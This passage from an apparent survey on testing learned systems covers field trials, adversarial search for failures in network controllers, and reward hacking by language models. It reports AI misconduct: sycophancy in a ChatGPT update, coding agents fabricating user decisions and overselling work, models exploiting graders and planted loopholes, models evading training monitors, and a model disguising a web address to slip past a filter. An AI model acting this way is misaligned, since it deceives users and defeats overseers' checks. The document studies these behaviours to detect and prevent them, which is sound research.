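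On each link, the sessions Netflix capped had about 5 percent lower throughput than the uncapped ones. But the capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12 percent higher throughput than the uncapped sessions on the other link. With less traffic, evening congestion on the mostly capped link began later and ended sooner, which helped both capped and uncapped sessions. Because both groups benefited, comparing them within one link could not detect the improvement.

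Few experimenters have two matching links, and only these two were suitable out of thousands at Netflix. Spang and colleagues recommend randomly choosing the old or new method each day and using it for nearly all the traffic in one network. When they simulated this design with data from the two links, it gave similar answers. But it is less safe than a small A/B test, because a bad algorithm would affect nearly everyone in that network for a day at a time.

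Interference probably had little effect on the main Puffer trial, since about 60 viewers spread across the United States seldom share a congested link. But nobody has measured it in that trial, and Spang and colleagues say nobody has measured it in published trials of streaming controllers generally.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of language models run A/B tests too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT at the time. The company ran automated evaluations and safety tests, had experienced staff talk with the new model, and finally tried it with a small number of users in an A/B test. That test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

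An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed this review in April 2025. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

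The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly. But the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the same kind of rating influenced both the training and the trial, a model that had learned to please its raters could be expected to do well in both. The Puffer trial was a better check on Pensieve because it measured picture quality, which was not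 part of Pensieve's reward.

OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment, and it did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Relying on short-term feedback may also have contributed, because flattery that is pleasant in one conversation can be harmful over many. In a statement that Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

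OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. That would have stopped this update, but it sacrifices part of a field trial's value, which is that it can show experts are wrong. In Puffer's trial, a rule that researchers had often used as an easy baseline outperformed more sophisticated ones. Testers' impressions can also block a good model. OpenAI also said it would add a direct measure of sycophancy. Direct measures avoid the problem of relying on impressions, but they work only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

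### Trials of programmers' productivity

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has used random assignment to study whether AI tools help with real programming. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

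Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The trial revealed an error that a survey of satisfied users would have missed. Its estimate applies to the tools of early 2025, which are long out of date.

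METR began a second trial in August 2025, but its results were unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

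Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40 percent. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 60 hours by hand and 52 with AI. The measured saving is then only 13 percent, even though every submitted task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

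The trial's 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero. METR considers the true savings likely to be larger, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones for which people expected AI to help most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

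METR's pilot study from November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to speed up the same script for training a language model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

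This design compares two models fairly, but it no longer shows how working with AI differs from working without it, and it covers only one task. Its outcome is the program's running time, which a grader in a training environment could measure just as easily. A trial with such an outcome can test whether a model's skill carries over to working with people, but not whether the model neglects unmeasured qualities.

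Productivity trials may also suffer from interference, because developers share reviewers much as senders share a link. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that gave agents to one developer in twenty would hardly lengthen the review queue, so it could overstate the gain from giving them to the whole firm.

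### Real coding sessions

Evidence from real use can be valuable without random assignment. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for misconduct rather than poor work. It covers 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents, drawn from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. The study used a language model to check each transcript against written rules for two kinds of behaviour. The first was overselling, which means describing work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The second was weakening the checks on the agent's work without permission. The study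 then used a second model to challenge every finding that the first had rated severe.

In one session, an agent was supposed to ask the user design questions, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question, saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final, and presented them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

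Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9 percent. These behaviours are hard to catch with ratings, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain. However, the study is observational. People chose which model to use for which task, so differences between models may reflect only the tasks they were given, and Transluce warns against comparing the models.

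A developer could combine the two approaches by assigning sessions to two models at random and having the same judge read the transcripts. Severe cases are rare, as stalls are, so the trial would have to be large. If one model oversold severely in 1.8 percent of sessions and the other did so 15 percent less often, a trial would need roughly 35,000 sessions with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most academic groups could not run a trial of that size, but a company with millions of users easily could.

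### Limits of field trials

Every trial has to measure something, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion because the measure is itself a proxy. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on an analysis of data on more than 100,000 developers by researchers from MIT and the Wharton School. With agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741 percent, proposed changes by 65 percent, and software releases by 20 percent. Even a perfect randomized trial would greatly overestimate the benefit if it counted lines of code. Time spent has a similar weakness as a measure. On Puffer, longer visits may have been a sign of better video, but people may also spend longer with a chatbot because it flatters them.

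Trials also miss rare harms. If a trial of 100,000 conversations finds no case of some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 million users who each have one conversation a week, that would allow up to 15,000 cases a week. A larger trial lowers this limit but exposes more people to the harm. Even a large trial can miss harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, if it ends after a week or two.

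Some systems are too dangerous to try out on the public. A bad streaming controller freezes a viewer's video for a few seconds, so Yan and colleagues could safely give people a version of Fugu that turned out to perform very badly. A developer who suspects that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack cannot responsibly release it to a random 1 percent of users to find out. OpenAI runs its safety checks before the A/B test for this reason. But those checks take place in artificial conditions, which may be as unrepresentative as a network simulator, and a model may notice that it is being tested.

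## Searching for the conditions in which a learned system fails

Field trials can miss rare failures, so network researchers have also searched deliberately for the conditions that cause them. In adversarial environment search, a program tests the controller on an artificial network, where failures don't harm real users, and varies conditions such as speed and delay until the controller performs badly.

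### Avoidable failures

*Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that produces network conditions in which a protocol does badly although good performance is possible. An adversary that looked only for the lowest score would soon find a connection that carries no data, which is useless because every controller fails there. The paper demonstrates the method on video streaming and congestion control, and also uses it to make learned controllers more robust.

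This goal requires a way to know what performance was possible. Gilad and colleagues relied on a model of optimal behaviour. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the learned controller with an existing hand-written rule. If the rule does much better on the same connection, the controller has room to improve there. The system searches for the conditions with the largest gap between the two, adds them to the training material, trains the controller further and searches again. Compared with controllers trained on randomly chosen conditions, those trained this way scored 8 to 25 percent higher at streaming, 14 to 24 percent higher at congestion control and 15 percent higher at balancing load.

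A small gap between the rule's performance and the controller's may mean that the conditions are hard or that the controller already performs well. It may also mean that both do badly when something better is possible, a case Genet does not account for. The choice of rule also matters, because when Xia and colleagues used a naive one as the reference, the resulting controller could still do worse than stronger rules.

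### Faults in the Linux kernel

Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, ran the search on real network software, mainly the hand-written congestion-control rules in Linux. Each of their test environments is a series of intervals with its own speed (1 to 100 megabits per second), delay (5 to 100 milliseconds) and duration (0.5 to 2.5 seconds). The score of an environment is

(reference's result − target's result) / the larger of the two

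where the target is the rule under test. If the target delivers 20 megabits per second and the reference 80, the score is 0.75. The AdvNet program keeps a collection of environments, recombines and alters the best ones, and repeats. In the same running time, this found environments with scores 23 percent higher on average than random guessing did.

The same environment can score differently from run to run because small timing differences affect the software. The highest score among hundreds of environments is therefore probably due in part to luck, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the top environments scored significantly lower when retested. Their program now uses the last tenth of its running time to retest the 25 best environments, dropping the lower-scoring half after each round.

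The researchers compared each of 17 Linux rules with the other 16, once on throughput alone and once on throughput and delay together. In 448 of these 544 comparisons, the program found an environment in which the target rule did worse than the reference rule. Every rule had a serious weakness relative to at least one other. But when throughput and delay counted equally, only 6 of the 16 references revealed a large weakness in BBR, so a tester using a single reference could easily have missed it.

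Some of the environments exposed faults in the Linux kernel. In one, the delay stayed high for about a second and then fell sharply, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender treated a delayed packet as lost and sent it again. When both copies arrived, the receiver failed to update its record and kept requesting a packet it already had. BBR stopped sending until a timer ran out. The search did not find this fault in a newer version of the kernel.

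A second fault appeared after 40 to 80 seconds of normal operation. The sender suddenly dropped to sending one packet at a time, waiting for each acknowledgement, and did not recover before the test ended. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

Real networks may never produce these exact sequences, but Ahmed and colleagues argue that software used across the whole Internet should work in unfamiliar conditions too. They recommend using their method alongside realistic tests. The kernel faults support their argument, because an error in how the receiver keeps its records is worth fixing however rarely it occurs.

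### How ReGuard measures regret

ReGuard, the system described in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, applies the search to learned controllers. Its developers tested Pensieve, a congestion controller called Sage, and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to one of ten servers. They define the regret of a controller π in a scenario e as

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e)

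A scenario is a complete sequence of network conditions, J is a policy's expected total reward in that scenario, and π*ₑ is the reference policy that earns the most in it. On a dead connection, the reference policy and the learned policy both earn little, so the regret is small.

The search has two levels. At the outer level, a program trained by reinforcement learning builds a scenario step by step, for example by choosing the next network speed. The operator sets limits, such as a maximum rate of packet loss, to keep the scenarios realistic. At the inner level, ReGuard runs several references in the same scenario and keeps the best result. For Sage, the references are BBR, CUBIC and an older rule called NewReno. Each runs in its own copy of the emulated network, and all the copies change speed at the same time. The outer program's reward is the regret, so it learns to build scenarios in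 which the controller does much worse than the best reference.

Suppose Sage earns 30 in some scenario, while BBR earns 80, CUBIC 50 and NewReno 45. The measured regret is 50. ReGuard's developers prove a bound on how far such a result can be from the worst case. If ẽ is the scenario that the search returns, then

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the regret found by the outer search may fall below the largest regret the search could have measured. In the truly worst scenario, the reference used may fall short of the best policy in the reference class by up to δ.

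The proof relies on the fact that a reference that falls short of the best one can only make the measured regret too small. In the example, the worst-case regret is therefore at least 50. If ε were 5 and δ were 10, it would be at most 65.

In practice nobody knows ε, and the theorem does not show that the outer search gets close to the worst scenario. A large regret proves that the controller has a weakness, but the search can return a small regret even when a weakness exists. The guarantee also concerns expected rewards, so a lucky run can overstate the regret, as retesting AdvNet's winners showed. If every policy in the reference class fails in the same scenario, the regret is small even though a better policy might exist.

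### Large gaps and simple repairs

The gaps ReGuard found were far larger than those on ordinary connections and workloads.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Best competing search | ReGuard | Share removed by first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 79% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 85% |

The often-quoted range of 43 to 64 percent comes from Park and Sage. For Sage and Pensieve, the best competing search was random guessing, and on Sage it found a gap nearly two thirds as large as the one ReGuard found.

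In one scenario with many small jobs, Park failed because it sent 97 percent of the smallest ones to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish first sent 81 percent of the same jobs to fast servers.

Pensieve's gap should be interpreted more cautiously, because its reference is a planner that knows the connection speed for the next few chunks and tries every combination of bitrates. No real player has this knowledge, so some of the regret is unavoidable. In the most extreme case, Pensieve requested the highest bitrate on a connection of 0.001 megabits per second, while the planner requested the lowest. At that speed, a 4-second chunk takes nearly five hours to download at the highest bitrate and 20 minutes at the lowest. The regret is enormous because the formula penalizes every second of stalling, even though no viewer would wait for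 either download.

Sage provides a clearer example. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, it delivered 94 percent less data than BBR because it cut its sending rate sharply after each loss, even though the link still had plenty of room. ReGuard tried to repair this by fine-tuning Sage, which means training the existing network further, on difficult scenarios. That recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage slower on ordinary connections. Sage uses the same weights on every link, so an update meant for lossy links also changes its behaviour on others.

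Rules that monitor the controller while it runs, without changing its weights, worked better. ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the successful reference, labels each risky situation "back off", "push harder" or "abstain", and turns the labels into short conditions on the controller's inputs. One rule for Pensieve forbids bitrates of 750 kilobits per second or more when the buffer is low, recent downloads were slow and the next chunk is large. If no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

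The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gaps. ReGuard then searched for weaknesses in the protected controllers and learned new rules from those weaknesses. After three rounds, Sage's gap had fallen to 3.8 percent. The rules also slightly improved performance under ordinary conditions.

Some of this success may come from the fact that the same search was used to find the repairs and to check them. Results were mixed on scenarios from other search methods. Sage's rules removed 98.5 percent of the gap on Genet's scenarios, but Pensieve's rules removed only 22 percent on scenarios from another search tool.

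### Corrupted inputs

*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when a controller receives false measurements. An adversary altered the controller's measurement of its lowest round-trip time by up to 50 percent. Use of the available bandwidth then fell by 15 percent for BBR and 10 percent for Vegas, both hand-written rules, and by 8 percent for Orca and 3 percent for Canopy, both learned controllers. This test measures resistance to an attack on the inputs rather than reward hacking.

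When the adversary changed the network's speed instead, the learned controllers again lost less performance than four hand-written rules (7 to 12 percent compared with 17 to 30 percent). The apparent conflict with ReGuard's results may arise because the two studies tested different controllers and used different measures. Chen and colleagues compared each controller with its own normal performance, whereas ReGuard compares it with the best alternative in the same scenario. A controller can therefore lose little by the first measure and still have a large regret.

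Retraining also worked better for Orca than it had for Sage. Training on the adversary's conditions raised Orca's use of the available bandwidth in difficult conditions from 85.5 to 91.7 percent, with almost no change in ordinary ones. Retraining may have worked less well for Sage because it used recordings of Sage's own runs in the scenarios where it failed, which would contain few examples of how to do better.

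### Why regret in the reward misses a hack

ReGuard measures regret with a reward much like the one used in training. For Pensieve, it uses the bitrate-based QoE formula. This works for failures that lower the reward, but not for reward hacking, which raises it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a search program tests a congestion controller scored by Aurora's formula, which rewards throughput and penalises delay and loss. The program compares the controller with a reference rule on three links, each with a capacity of 500 packets per second. One is the shared link from the earlier example, in which one sender crowds out another.

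| Link | Controller's reward | Reference's reward | Regret in reward | Slowest sender's packets per second, with controller / with reference | Regret in that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one sender | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0 | 500 / 500 | 0 |
| 2 percent random loss, one sender | 360 | 4,360 | 4,000 | 50 / 450 | 400 |
| Shared with a second sender | 4,200 | 2,400 | −1,800 | 50 / 250 | 200 |

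The search returns the lossy link, where the controller sends almost nothing. On the shared link, the controller takes 90 percent of the capacity and leaves the other sender with a fifth of its fair share. Yet when the links are ranked by regret, the shared link falls below the ordinary one, where nothing goes wrong. It would rank even lower if the controller took more capacity and earned a higher reward.

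The same holds for any reward. In symbols, the earlier test for reward hacking is

J_reward(π) > J_reward(reference) and J_result(π) < J_result(reference)

Under the first condition, the regret measured in the reward is negative, so a search that maximises this regret moves away from hacks. Finding hacks requires a measure of success that is independent of the reward, such as the slowest sender's throughput in the last columns. By that measure, the shared link is a serious failure.

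Choosing the best of several references can make the problem worse. ReGuard picks the reference with the highest reward, and on a shared link that could be the one that takes the most bandwidth. The controller would then appear to underperform, and the resulting rule would make it send more aggressively. ReGuard leaves fairness between senders in its reward for Sage to future work, so the reported repairs don't show whether the protected Sage takes more bandwidth from others.

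Ahmed and colleagues ran searches with an independent measure, the throughput of a competing sender. In one environment, the competing sender, CUBIC, got 12 times as much throughput as BBR version 1. When they replaced BBR version 1 with version 3, BBR got 11.6 times as much as CUBIC. A test of BBR's own throughput would have counted this as a great improvement. The researchers attribute the reversal to faults they had already found in BBR. BBR was not trained on a reward, so this is not a case of reward hacking, but it shows how much a test's result can depend on which sender's throughput the tester measures.

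### Programs written by language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, applied adversarial search to the programs that language models write in AI-driven systems research. Their tool, AIChilles, compares each new program with the human-written program that the language model was meant to improve. It looks for valid workloads on which the new program crashes, or on which it takes much longer, uses much more memory or finds a worse solution than the original.

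The tool first reads the evaluator's code to list the quantities that define a workload, such as the number of processors. A language model works out which combinations make sense, and trial runs confirm that the original program can handle them. Four agents, one for each kind of weakness, then search for workloads. Zhou and colleagues found that a single agent tended to discover one crash and then produce variations of it. To avoid such repetition, the tool also records how often each line of the new program runs and skips workloads that produce a pattern it has already recorded.

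The tests covered 30 program settings, from five tasks, three search frameworks and two language models, and revealed 49 distinct weaknesses. Of these, 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 solution quality.

One program decided how many copies to make of each expert in a language model. It placed the copies in batches of up to 20, using a list of the busiest experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list had only eight entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth. The original program placed one copy at a time and did not crash.

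The six quality failures resemble distribution shift, because the program's own score falls on unfamiliar workloads. Many of the time and memory failures are closer to reward hacking. The evaluator for scheduling database transactions scored the schedule but not the computation used to find it, so a program could do well by searching through a huge number of schedules. In a real database, a scheduler that runs for seconds could delay transactions that take milliseconds. But an operator might accept a longer calculation for a much better plan, so the number of weaknesses depends partly on how much extra time the tester allows.

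Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses by warning the language model about all four kinds in its prompt, but this did not work well enough. Next, they ran AIChilles on every candidate program and subtracted 100 points if the tool found a weakness. The final programs had no weaknesses that the tool could detect, but in two of the five tasks they lost most of their advantage over human-written programs.

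| Task | Improvement over the human program, original search | With AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Placing models on processors | 19% | 0% |
| Scheduling transactions | 49% | 3.9% |
| Balancing load between experts | 12% | 21% |

The last row shows that removing weaknesses does not always reduce performance. Where the gain shrank, part of the original gain had probably come from ignoring things the evaluator did not measure. AIChilles was also used to select the winners, so a different tool might still find faults in them.

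### Looking for loopholes in frontier systems

In frontier AI, similar searches look for loopholes in a task or its grader, sometimes before training or a costly run begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes one used with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Before a run, a second agent checks this setup for patterns that led to reward hacking in the past.

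Eleven mathematicians used the system for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. The checking agent caught common loopholes, but new ones often appeared during the runs. For example, one program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The agent missed inventive hacks partly because Bäuerle and colleagues built its instructions from known patterns. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The evidence comes from interviews and usage records, so it does not establish how many hacks the checks prevented.

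**Planted loopholes** give a more exact measurement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a small file system to a set of text games. Depending on the game, it contains a hidden file with the solution, game code with an exploitable bug, or a file that lets the agent read or change its opponent's instructions. A program handles every action and records whether the agent used one of these loopholes. This record is separate from the score, so it shows when an agent hacked the game even if the agent won.

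Across 12 models, all older than today's strongest, agents hacked on average in 17.2 percent of trials, each a series of three games. How often a model hacked depended heavily on the type of loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited bugs in 28 percent of trials, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent. A test with only one type of loophole would have ranked the models quite differently.

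Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacks in the prompt reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept their memory from game to game, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. The researchers chose these conditions by hand, but an automated adversarial environment search could use the hack rate as an independent measure and look for the conditions that raise it most.

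Tests with planted loopholes, however, count only the hacks that use those loopholes. They also count any reading of a hidden solution as a hack, even if the agent was opening every file to see what was there.

### Penalties and screening during training

A developer who can detect hacks can also use the detector in training. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways to do this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had to solve programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would check the answer, but not that the model could define this function itself and so replace the real tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of cases. It discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps, and after training it hacked in 79 percent of cases.

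The experiments used two remedies. A penalty subtracts points from an answer that a monitor flags as a hack. Screening removes the answer from the training update. With a perfect monitor, which checked each answer against the full set of real tests, penalties reduced hacking to about 0 percent and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. The models trained with these remedies also both solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

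Screening was probably weaker because it never discourages any behavior. If a model writes a correct program and also replaces the tests, that is only an attempted hack, so the monitor lets the answer through. The model can then learn to replace the tests more often, even though full hacks are screened out.

Real monitors make mistakes, and a penalty can then be too small. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a detected hack loses 1 point, and the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks. A hack earns 1 point at first, so on average it keeps 0.1. If the model can honestly solve only 5 percent of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.05 on average. Training will still favour hacking, although the monitor catches nine hacks in ten. A penalty slightly above 1.05 points would reverse this, but it would also cost honest answers more when the monitor flags them by mistake. (The percentages are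 invented, but the same problem occurred in one of the training runs.)

Accuracy alone did not determine how well a monitor worked. One monitor, a probe, checked the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. It was right about 80 percent of the time, yet penalties based on it stopped hacking in all three runs. When penalties were based on a monitor artificially degraded to 90 percent accuracy, one of the three runs failed, which brought the average hack rate to 15 percent. With so few runs, chance may explain the difference.

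There were also signs that the model learned to evade the monitors. In runs where hacking became established, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. One monitor was another language model, which judged long answers less reliably. In one run, the answers grew unusually long and the monitor missed hacks. A monitor used in training becomes part of the reward, so the model can exploit its errors too. To check the result, a developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, which here was the full set of real tests.

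### When no trusted method exists

In the network studies, the reference proves that success was possible. Frontier models often work on tasks that have no such reference. An earlier model can serve as one, much as BBR version 1 did for version 3, and reveal where the new model has become worse. But it can't reveal failures on tasks that are too hard for both models, and if both trained on the same flawed grader, they may have learned the same bad behavior.

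A second option is to compare the system with itself, which requires no other method as a reference. Ahmed and colleagues tested software that sends data over two network paths at once, and required only that it never do worse with two paths than with one. All four Linux methods they tested broke this rule, and one lost 85.5 percent of its throughput in one environment. For an agent, the developer could run the same task with a loophole open and closed, as in tests with hardened environments. A large drop in the score with the loophole closed suggests that the agent had been using it, but the developer has to know about the loophole first.

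Impossible tasks can reveal reward hacking in AI agents, although a dead connection reveals nothing about a video controller because every controller fails on it. An agent that gets full marks on a task nobody can solve honestly must have exploited the grader, so no reference is needed. It is hard, though, to make a task impossible without making its instructions confusing. *Steering RL Training* avoided incorrect tests for this reason, since a model that changes a wrong test may be trying to correct it.

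An independent measure of success is harder to replace than a reference. Hidden tests can measure success for many programs, and a proof checker can do so for formal mathematics. For research plans or advice, developers usually have to rely on the judgement of people or of another model. Searching for answers that such a judge scores badly will turn up some good work that the judge has misunderstood, and a search for high-scoring answers may find the judge's weaknesses, as the small model did with its long answers.

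## Knowing the task, the grader and the test

Network researchers can test a controller without worrying that it will detect the test. Pensieve picks a bitrate from 25 numbers about the connection and the video, and none of them shows whether it is streaming to a viewer or being tested by a researcher. A frontier model receives text, which can contain clues about what the person who wrote a task wanted, how a program will score the answer, and whether anyone will use that answer.

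Strategic awareness is a system's ability to represent its task, its grader or its being tested, and to act on that. To represent something in this sense, a system only needs an internal state that tracks it and affects what the system does, so the term implies nothing about consciousness. Four abilities matter for reward hacking:

- representing what the designer wants, as something separate from what earns reward
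- representing the grader
- acting differently when tested
- carrying a learned habit of cheating into other conduct

The spread of cheating to other behavior is more a possible result of awareness than a form of it. It belongs in this section because it can only happen in a system that uses the same weights for many kinds of work.

### Does a streaming controller have any of them?

Suppose Mao and colleagues learned that viewers hate a blurred opening. Pensieve has no input for this preference, so they would have to change the QoE formula and train a new network.

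The critic, which predicts future reward during training, is the closest thing Pensieve has to a representation of the grader, but it doesn't separate the reward formula from the network conditions. If an engineer changes the formula after training without changing the weights, Pensieve still chooses the same bitrates.

Bad behavior can spread within a controller's single task. For example, fine-tuning the congestion controller Sage on lossy links also made it slower on ordinary links. But the only harm a controller can do by overvaluing bits is to choose bitrates badly, because it has no reports to falsify and no monitor to switch off.

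It is harder to rule out that a controller acts differently when tested. Suppose engineers add round-trip time to Pensieve's inputs and train it partly on live viewers and partly in an emulator like that of Yan and colleagues, where the delay is always 40 milliseconds. If speeds are steadier in the emulator than on real connections, the controller may learn to request large chunks whenever the delay stays at exactly 40. It will then request large chunks more readily in the emulator than with real viewers, which will look as if it is responding to being tested.

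An engineer can check this by swapping the inputs. The controller will act boldly for a real viewer whose delay stays at 40 milliseconds and cautiously in an emulator whose delay varies, because it responds to delay, which only happens to differ between the two settings.

A frontier model, like the controller, responds only to its inputs, and a hidden unit in the controller that reacts to a constant delay might even count as a tiny representation of the emulator. However, that unit reacts to one cue, and it may fail if somebody sets the delay to 55 milliseconds. A frontier model can infer that it is being tested from a file name, an implausible story or a phrase it has never seen before, and can use that inference in any task. Researchers can also change what the model believes about a test or a grader while keeping the prompt identical, so a difference in inputs can't explain any resulting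 change in behaviour.

### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025, METR varied the wording of a task's prompt and counted how often a model hacked its reward. Rogero reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
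| The script will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All of these rates are multiples of 5 percent, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt. In that case, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is only two attempts, which chance could easily explain. The table doesn't show whether such requests help slightly or not at all, but they clearly didn't come close to stopping the behaviour. Instructions worked better against leaked answers in *Shortcutting the Fix*.

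The rates alone also don't show that the model knew what the designer wanted, because a model that misunderstood "cheat" would hack just as often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, describes a case that gives more direct evidence. Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt. Its written reasoning described the next step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but the command disguised the web address so that the filter would not recognise it. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and the output described a deliberate trick to get past the filter. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, but the disguised address is separate evidence, since a simple check would not have needed it.

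Training a model on the rule itself does not reliably help either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, a list of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They used invented documents about the rules, worked examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge that scored answers on how well they followed the rules. They then trained the model in coding environments where cheating increased the reward.

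The final evaluation used coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, a model that had never learned the rules went from hacking 3 percent of the time to 38 percent after training in the hackable environments. The models that had learned the rules also learned to hack, even when the training continued to reward following the rules, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. Learning the rules did have some lasting effect, since these models still hacked less on short writing tasks unlike the coding ones.

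In a parallel experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models that had learned the rules argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the model without the rules. Both kinds of model eventually gave harmful answers about equally often, so knowing the rules changed the reasoning more than the behaviour.

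This weakens one lesson from the study of network rewards, that designers can narrow the gap between reward and intended objective by writing down what they left out. Astraea, for example, shared links better once its reward included fairness. A developer can tell a frontier model in plain language what is missing, but this helps only if the model misunderstood the objective. If training has rewarded something else, the model may represent the developer's intent accurately and still act against it.

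### What the model believes about its grader

A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended objective, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on them. Both copies then received the same programming tasks. If R is the share of answers in style f, G the grader and D the opposing authority, the measure is

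R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to include an opposing authority because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and adopt the style to please the users. An early version of the experiment had this problem when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and complied.

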